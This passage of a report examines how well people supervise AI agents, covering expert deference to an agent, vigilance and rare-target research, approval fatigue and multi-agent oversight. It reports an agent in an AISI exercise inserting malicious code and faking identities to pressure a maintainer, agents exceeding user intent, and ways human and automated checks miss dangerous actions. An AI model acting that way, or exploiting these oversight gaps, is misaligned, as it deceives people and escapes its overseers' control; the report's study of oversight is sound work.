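Agents also make choices that no test could mark as wrong. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied how far experts defer to an agent on such choices in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, each worked with Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend an advisory programme to all its farms or end it.

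The task included four analytical decisions, each with two reasonable options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or their changes over time;
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
- whether to weight farms by production or count them equally.

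A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, when chance would give 50%. Those who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

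The agent's view on the final recommendation had a smaller estimated effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned positions on the analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion more through early choices about method than by arguing for the conclusion itself.

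When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, since people asked to justify a method usually give reasons without saying where they heard them, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. But someone reading their explanations could not easily have told how much the agent had contributed.

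None of this counts as missing an error, because a miss requires a fact that the reviewer got wrong, and both options here were defensible. Suppose the advisory programme raised yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 6%. Yield per unit of cost would then fall by about 1%. The cooperative wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%, so it would have reason to extend the programme if it measured productivity by yield per hectare, and to end it if it used yield per unit of cost. An analyst could check every line of the code, find it correct, and still have let the agent choose the measure. Hit rates and false alarm rates cannot capture this, because neither choice is the harmful one.

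Deferring to an agent may even be sensible when it is competent and the options are equally good. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reported serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. Median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. An analyst who rejected the agent's help to stay independent might have produced worse work.

Deferring to the agent becomes a problem when other people treat the analyst's judgment as independent. If twenty teams use the same agent and it favours the same measure each time, their agreement looks like twenty separate confirmations but may reflect only the agent's preference. More testing would not reveal this. Turner advises that analysts should be able to explain how their conclusions might change under the alternatives. In the cooperative's case, the analyst would calculate the result both ways and tell the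 board that the recommendation depends on the measure.

The trial has its own limits. Anthropic, which makes the agent, ran it, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick noted. The agent was also instructed to argue for one side, and an agent that set out both options evenly might have much less influence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) treats the results as a problem for human oversight. They are one in the sense that a person's signature on an analysis is weak evidence of who made its main choices.

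### A maintainer who refused an agent's code

Human reviewers do catch serious problems, sometimes when an agent is pressing them to approve its work. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents through a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In the most serious episode in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

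The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had asked for the code and needed it to finish their task, while the maintainer was judging an outsider's contribution and lost nothing by refusing. Maintainers of public software also have reason to expect hostile contributions, and this one could consider the contributor's conduct as well as the code. These differences probably made refusal easier, though a single case cannot show how much each mattered.

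The case also does not give a detection rate. AISI catalogued only 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them connected to one sustained effort by one agent, and many did not involve a reviewer. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, rather than relying only on attempts that outsiders had noticed, and found such actions in 10 of them.

AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. By then the agent's code had reached people outside the institute. AISI found no real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

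## Vigilance: why detection falls over time and when errors are rare

AISI credited human vigilance with averting harm, meaning that people noticed the problem in time. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. Two effects limit this ability. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection the longer a person monitors. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even during a short watch. A supervisor who spends an afternoon reading an agent's log for one dangerous command in a thousand could suffer from both, even with no other task competing for attention.

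### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job. A hand moved around a blank clock face in equal steps but jumped twice the usual distance at rare and irregular moments. Participants watched for two hours and reported each double jump. Their detection rate fell by 10% to 15% in the first half-hour and more gradually over the remaining 90 minutes.

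Mackworth, who published the first results in 1948, also tested ways to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An employer who responds to a missed error by reminding staff to concentrate is therefore using a remedy that failed in the earliest experiments. More recently, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) report in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that feedback reduces the decline by an amount that depends on the person's cognitive ability.

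The steep early fall in detection appears in group averages. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals seldom follow the smooth curve, and that some experiments find no decline. Mackworth's half-hour figure is therefore a poor basis for deciding how long a particular supervisor can safely watch.

### Which tasks produce a larger decline

Weak signals make the decline worse. A radar operator is unlikely to miss a large flashing light at the end of a watch but may well miss a faint dot. Along with signal strength, the features researchers have studied most are the event rate (how many items a person has to judge per minute) and the demand on memory.

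Memory matters because some judgments require a comparison with something no longer in view. A supervisor who sees only the new version of a file has to remember what the old one contained, while one who sees both side by side can compare them directly. Parasuraman tested both kinds of comparison in 1979, using sounds played 15 or 30 times a minute. In the direct version, participants listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the memory version, every sound was a tone and they listened for one slightly louder than usual. Detections fell over 45 minutes in all four conditions, but sensitivity (*d′*) fell only when participants had to compare from memory at the faster rate.

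Later evidence complicated this result by showing that a faster stream of events doesn't always produce a larger loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses in most of them, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. When people compared simple sights or sounds from memory, the loss was larger at high event rates than at low ones (0.72 against 0.38). When they compared such stimuli directly, it was slightly smaller at high rates (0.74 against 0.91), although only seven conditions tested the low rate.

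### What each explanation predicts

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the vigilance decrement. The theories differ most clearly in what they predict when a task becomes harder or the watcher becomes more motivated.

According to the **low-arousal** explanation, detection declines because monotony lowers a person's general alertness. If so, a more stimulating task or a stimulant drug should slow the decline. Klein and Feltmate report that caffeine and other stimulants reversed the decline in rats, and that caffeine reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders. These results support a role for alertness, but they do not explain why demanding tasks also produce a decline.

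Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews gave the opposite account in their 2008 paper, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. They argued that monitoring draws on limited attentional resources, which a person cannot replenish without stopping. Performance should therefore decline faster on harder tasks, and several experiments have found that it does. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance dropped more when a task required both spatial and verbal memory than when it required only one.

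Hemmerich and colleagues describe other experiments with the opposite result, in which people did worse on an undemanding monitoring task than on a dual task, and better when the task became more varied or engaging. One study found a pronounced decline under both low and high mental load but none at an intermediate level. That would reconcile the two sets of results, but researchers have not always replicated this finding.

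**Mind-wandering.** Bored people may turn their attention to their own thoughts. Consistent with this, experiments have found that people report more unrelated thoughts as their detections fall. According to the resource-control theory, the mind wanders more later in the task because people become less able, or less inclined, to keep directing resources at the task, although the supply of resources stays constant. The theory predicts that control over attention will weaken along with detection. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found both declines, but the correlation between them was fairly small, and another study found no loss of control.

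**Shifting motivation.** According to the opportunity-cost model, people keep weighing the benefit of staying on a task against what else they could be doing, often without realizing it. Making the task more worthwhile should therefore slow the decline in performance. Two recent studies that Lupiáñez and colleagues review support this. Participants who were more motivated or interested showed smaller increases in mind-wandering and in the use of other media, and their performance declined less.

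This is hard for the depletion theory to explain, because motivation should not restore a depleted resource. The theory could still hold if motivated people draw on a reserve they would otherwise save. Rewards have improved performance only in brief bursts, which is roughly what one would expect if people were using up such a reserve. The two theories are therefore harder to tell apart than they first appear.

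People's descriptions of how they supervise agents fit the motivational account best. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, who adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use the AI's output directly in high-priority work but accepted it readily when little was at stake. Some reduced their oversight deliberately, and others did so without noticing at the time. However, these interviews concern decisions about whether to check, so they are evidence about complacency as much as about vigilance.

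### Do people see less, or object less?

A fall in detections doesn't show what has changed in the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor who stopped 8 of the 10 harmful actions among 1,000 stops only 5 out of 10 later in the day. The table gives three possible explanations. Only the first two appeared in the earlier comparison of supervisors.

| What has changed | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 990) | Calculated *d′* | Calculated *c* |
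|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of the day) | 8 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| The supervisor wants more evidence before objecting | 5 | 6 or 7 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| The supervisor is worse at telling harmful from harmless | 5 | 210 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The supervisor stops looking at three actions in every eight | 5 | 31 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

If only the criterion moves, from 0.4 to about 1.24, the hit rate drops from 80% to 50% and false alarms almost disappear. The last row describes lapses, where the supervisor judges as well as ever when looking, and with the same criterion. Because the formulas assume a judgment about every action, they show lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) argues that detection rates alone hide these differences.

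Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether detection falls during a watch because people adopt a stricter criterion or because they become less sensitive. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion becomes stricter, while Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found that sensitivity falls. By the late 1970s the evidence favoured Broadbent and Gregory. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reported that experiments consistently found a stricter criterion, and that sensitivity fell by around 20% in the experiments where it fell significantly. See and colleagues later analysed 138 conditions, and their results seemed to show that losses of sensitivity were common.

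Some of those losses may be artefacts of too few false alarms. Suppose each part of an experiment contains 20 harmless actions. At first the supervisor catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops one harmless one (5%), which gives a *d′* of about 2.5. Later, with a stricter criterion, the supervisor catches 50% and stops no harmless ones. The formula can't use a rate of zero, so researchers commonly count zero false alarms as half of one, which here gives a rate of 2.5%. The calculated *d′* is then 1.96, about a fifth lower, although the supervisor's ability hasn't changed. The artefact can therefore be as large as the loss Swets described.

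Thomson and colleagues (2016) tested this idea by giving people a reason to make false alarms. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words were lures that named animals without four legs. Sensitivity appeared to fall over time when the researchers counted all the words, but when they counted only the targets and lures, sensitivity stayed the same and the criterion still became stricter.

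Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the method and the argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. A newer method varies the strength of the signal and fits a curve to the responses, which lets researchers estimate lapses separately. An early study using this method found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied it to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. In a 2026 experiment that Lupiáñez and colleagues cite, McCarley and colleagues found changes in the criterion, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity.

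Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity may fall in some tasks. For supervision, though, stricter criteria and lapses are now better supported explanations. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people can often still recognise a harmful action after a long watch.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a laboratory stand-in for baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers changed only how often a tool appeared, not how hard the pictures were to search.

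Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the effect with two thresholds that both change when targets become rare. One is the familiar criterion for judging whether an item is a target, and the other is a quitting threshold, which governs how long a person searches before deciding that nothing is there. In a code review, a stricter criterion would mean reading the faulty line and letting it pass, while a lower quitting threshold would mean moving on before reaching it.

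*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting a target (a standardised effect of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The analysis also left out more than half of the qualifying comparisons because Caruso and colleagues lacked the data to include them.

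When errors are rare, a stricter criterion is reasonable up to a point. If the supervisor in the table raises the criterion from 0.4 to 1.24, they miss three more harmful actions and raise about 44 fewer false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a missed error costs less than about 14 times as much as a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes $5 of a developer's time and each missed error costs $2,000, the supervisor saves about $220 and loses $6,000. The danger is that people adjust their criterion to how often errors occur without adjusting it enough to what those errors cost.

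The same adjustment may explain part of the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which suggests that people begin a watch expecting more targets than there are. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer targets, so both detections and false alarms fall. A supervisor new to a reliable agent could make the same adjustment over days instead of minutes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

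### How much of this applies to software agents

Mackworth's double jump lasted only an instant, whereas a line in a log or a faulty function stays on the screen until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments, which use fleeting signals, and medical screening, in which experts can study an image for as long as they like. This difference could determine whether detection falls over time, because Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when signals remain in view. Controlling the pace also seems to help, and a developer who reviews finished code can slow down, reread a function or stop for the day.

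Live supervision is more like Mackworth's clock test. A command that deletes a database remains in the log, but the chance to stop it may last only a few seconds. Someone watching an agent live also has to remember its earlier actions to judge whether the latest one makes sense, which adds the kind of memory load that worsened performance in Parasuraman's experiment. A supervisor who reviews the log afterwards is more likely to notice the error but can no longer prevent it.

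Breast cancer screening is a useful test of how well the laboratory results transfer, because it involves trained people, real stakes, rare targets and images that stay in view. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. As the readers worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly, so the usual decrement did not appear. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn that even robust laboratory findings may not apply directly to real work.

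In an earlier analysis of more than 170,000 cases at one screening centre, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (2012), Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues found that readers called women back for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Readers seem to apply a more lenient criterion just after a rest, which might explain why false alarms fall. The result doesn't show that the extra recalls found more cancers.

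The prevalence effect seems to carry over to real work better than the vigilance decrement does. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half were positive, they missed 12%. Cancer's rarity in normal screening probably explains the difference, but the session also differed from clinical work in other ways, and the radiologists may have taken more care in a study.

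Agents' errors, unlike double jumps, also vary in kind. One action may expose a password, while the next mishandles refunds or changes the wrong file. Each kind is much rarer than errors as a whole, which matters if supervisors form a separate expectation for each kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 1% of an agent's actions were harmful, spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind would make up 0.1% of actions and fall in the second group. Code reviewers may do better than the players, because one general question, such as whether a command can be undone, covers many kinds of error.

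Feedback could weaken or strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when participants learned after every picture whether they had been right. In some other tasks, people who received no feedback didn't become more reluctant to report rare targets, and sometimes became less reluctant. Supervisors rarely learn about their misses, which suggests that the effect may be weaker for them than in laboratory studies. But passing tests are also a kind of feedback, and they make a supervisor's approval look correct even if the change contains a silent error. After hundreds of these apparent successes, a supervisor could come to believe that errors are rarer than they are.

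They could also affect how long a reviewer keeps looking. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) found in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* that when people received no feedback about missed targets, the time they needed to find targets influenced when they gave up. Most of the errors a code reviewer notices are probably obvious ones, found within a minute or two. If reviewers base the length of their searches on those errors, they will stop too soon to find one like the error in the timetable task.

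Peter Hancock objects more generally to applying vigilance research outside the laboratory. He argues that the decrement is largely a product of the experiment, because researchers impose a long and pointless watch on people who would never choose it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving consistently find that drivers get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. Automated driving resembles live supervision of an agent because the system does most of the work and the person must be ready to intervene. Hancock's objection still applies somewhat to a developer who can choose when to check, but less to an employee whose whole job is to watch agents that other people use.

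There is almost no direct evidence about agents. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that measure hour by hour how well people detect an AI agent's errors are very hard to find, and none of the agent studies discussed so far measured this. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, detection improved from the first round to the second, but participants had learned between rounds which programs were wrong. Studies of permission prompts are closer to direct evidence because they follow decisions over many requests, but a person who clicks "allow" out of habit isn't necessarily failing to detect anything.

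People in industry often assume that the findings transfer completely. Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, told American Banker, in *Another potential AI problem*, that reviewers will tune out if they check a system every day and never find anything wrong. The article also reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals in which 34%, the largest share, named deference to AI output as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework. These are informed opinions, but the evidence from mammogram readers is a reason not to treat them as established.

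A long experiment could settle much of this if researchers planted errors at a steady rate in several hours of an agent's work and recorded what the supervisor opened and approved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the simpler measure of whether people disagree with the agent less often over time. In the 1,000-action example, objections drop from 58 to about 12 when the criterion becomes stricter, a much larger change than the three extra misses. But objections would also fall if the agent had improved, so only the planted errors could show whether the supervisor had become worse at catching them.

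## Too many actions and approval requests for one person

In most vigilance experiments, people watch a single stream of signals. A developer may have several agents running at once and hundreds of approval requests to answer in a day. This volume weakens supervision because the supervisor may have too little time for each action, start approving requests out of habit, or be busy with one agent when another goes wrong. These problems need different remedies. A developer who clicks "allow" out of habit won't necessarily read more carefully if given more time.

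### Fifteen seconds per action

Suppose one person supervises eight agents, and each agent takes 30 actions an hour that someone should review. That makes 240 actions an hour, which leaves the supervisor 15 seconds for each if they do nothing else.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, or about five tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word). It also cites a study in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second. Even a single agent can therefore write six to nine times faster than its supervisor can read.

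Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver also has to judge each request as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. If a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor can check only 60 of the 240 actions. If they pick those 60 at random and detect 60% of the errors in them, they will catch 15% of all errors.

Choosing the riskiest actions to review would improve on that figure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers settle for good-enough checks when they review an agent's work, and describes these checks as necessary adaptations rather than lazy shortcuts. A supervisor who does this isn't complacent, because even a diligent person couldn't check everything. The mistake is giving one person eight agents, though developers often do this to themselves by starting another agent while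 waiting for the last one.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced the problem of divided attention earlier, when they asked how many robots one operator could control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. The usual formula is

fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

where *N* is the neglect time, or how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and *I* is the interaction time it then needs from the operator. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While the first agent works, the supervisor gives four minutes to each of the other five and returns just as the first needs help again.

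This is an ideal schedule, in which no two agents need help at once and the supervisor is busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the example takes a sixth of the supervisor's time, so four agents would keep the supervisor busy 67% of the time, just under that level.

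Cummings and Mitchell also add a waiting time, *W*, to the formula:

fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

An agent waits when the supervisor is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. With four minutes of waiting per cycle, fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 3.5, so the supervisor can handle three agents. In a simulation where each operator supervised four uncrewed aircraft, waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of what the aircraft were doing. The reduction was still 36% when the aircraft were highly automated and operators had to step in only for exceptions.

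The interaction time can also grow as agents are added, because the supervisor has to remember what each one is doing. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at a research organisation who regularly run several coding sessions in parallel, most commonly three. One developer described concentrating on one window and then being unable to remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. The developers were most likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed immediate attention.

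Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models in *Fan-Out Revisited* and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can handle. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the further the number a person can actually handle falls below the theoretical limit.

Fan-out has a more basic weakness for software agents, because it measures how many agents a person can keep working and ignores how many errors the person catches. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a version of this problem in robots. A robot closing quickly on its target may be heading into a dead end, so its current performance looks good while it makes no real progress. A coding agent that has made a silent error looks just as productive. If its supervisor approves each request in five seconds without reading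 it, the formula gives a fan-out of 241.

Better displays can let one person supervise more agents without supervising them better. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans parallel work and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried it on short coding tasks. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at peak. But they did not report significantly more control, or more success in redirecting the agents when they intervened.

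### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to start approving requests out of habit after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

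The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic ran the same commands through the automatic check that now reviews actions by default in Claude Code. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
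|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone missed 116 commands. Having a tester review every prompt as well would have stopped 6 of them, leaving 110. Testers would have refused about 16 if they had spotted these commands as often as the others, so the commands that the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to spot. A second reviewer who tends to miss the same commands as the first adds less protection than their overall detection rate suggests.

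Stopping those six commands also took a lot of work. If each session had only 20 prompts, the testers would have answered about 21,000 in total. At ten seconds each, that comes to nearly ten hours of reviewing for each extra command stopped. This could still be worthwhile if each command would have destroyed a company's main database, but few employers would choose to use their developers' attention this way.

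### How much of this is fatigue?

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check blocked the same share throughout. The testers' later rate was only slightly higher than the 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline, though part of it could be a vigilance decrement. The decline may also reflect who was in each group, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and testers who click without reading get through more prompts.

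Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because the early testers already missed about 83% of the commands. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving requests in their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have seen no reason to care what happened in a test project.

This matters for the popular argument that too many requests make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent the reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% it had scored as riskiest, 42% got through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Anthropic's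 testers started at 17%, far below the simulated reviewer's 100%. Fewer requests might have kept them at that level but would not have raised it.

### Would people do better in real work?

The testers had no personal stake in the project, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, and dangerous commands are probably rarer in ordinary work than one per session. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the experiment also can't show whether people become more careful after catching one.

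Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result when announcing that the check would replace manual prompts as the default. The experiment also gives no false alarm rate for the check, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's real work, so indiscriminate blocking probably does not explain the result.

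That earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user knows what they meant by "clean up the PR", so people may contribute more in such cases than the six extra catches suggest. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

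Detection rates were much higher in two other studies. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

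| Study | Who decided | Share of requests that were dangerous or unauthorised | Share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 39% | About 60% |

In Wauters's game, players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. People can evidently recognise such commands when they are looking for them. The difference resembles the prevalence effect, but rarity is not the only possible explanation, because the game's players also knew that their task was to spot threats and made only about ten decisions per play.

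Yan's study also gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts automatically lead to better decisions. A second group decided on only ten actions, because a model had already allowed eight harmless ones. They blocked 54% of the unauthorised actions, no better than the people who approved everything by hand. With just 18 actions in the day, though, neither group had time to get worn down. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person can welcome something they didn't ask for. For example, 88% of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

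Evidence from real coding sessions is consistent with Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the automatic check, according to this grading. However, users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Long and colleagues cite another experiment, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage a coding agent had inserted.

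Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The evidence indicates that people detect few of the rare dangerous commands in routine prompts, but the exact figure of 13.6% comes from one artificial project and one set of commands.

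### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is some evidence that many are clicking reflexively, but careful users would also approve most prompts if nearly all the actions were harmless. The good supervisor in the earlier 1,000-action example approved 94% of actions.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave more direct evidence of habit. They described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A tool that treats repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants could therefore be wrong, because the user may have approved some actions without reviewing them.

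Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. One likely reason is that plans give them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least information, while plans and displays of changed lines give the most. Plans also arrive less often and before any work has started, when changing direction is easy.

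But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that they are good at finding errors in plans. A command offers fewer such reasons to object. Comparing how well people supervise plans and commands would require planting errors of similar severity in both.

Many users approve some actions in advance so that they see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that allow, for example, anything run through Python. Rules like that are almost as permissive, because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

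A user who writes such a rule may be making a reasonable choice, for instance in a disposable copy of a project. They may also be tired of answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The study concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. It collected only cases of damage, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

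People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

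That reading is plausible. If it is right, fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision. But users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that people follow the work closely enough to steer it, but catching a dangerous command before it runs takes closer attention. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

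### Oversight saturation

Supervision becomes harder still when agents pass work to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act too fast and on too large a scale for the people overseeing them to keep up. Unlike approval fatigue, which affects individual reviewers, saturation is a property of the whole arrangement and can occur even if every reviewer is fresh and attentive.

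One instruction from a user can lead a coordinating agent to start several others, each of which takes its own actions. If eight agents can all exchange work, something could go wrong in any of 28 pairs. With 16 agents, the number of actions roughly doubles, but the number of pairs rises to 120. Not every pair will communicate, but the supervisor still has to understand more than the individual actions.

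A person who reviews each action separately may also miss harm caused by a combination of actions. Suppose one agent copies customer records into a temporary folder to test a program, and another publishes that folder so colleagues can see the test results. Each request looks reasonable by itself, but together the actions expose the customer records. Reid and colleagues note that the reasoning behind a decision can be spread over several agents and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it.

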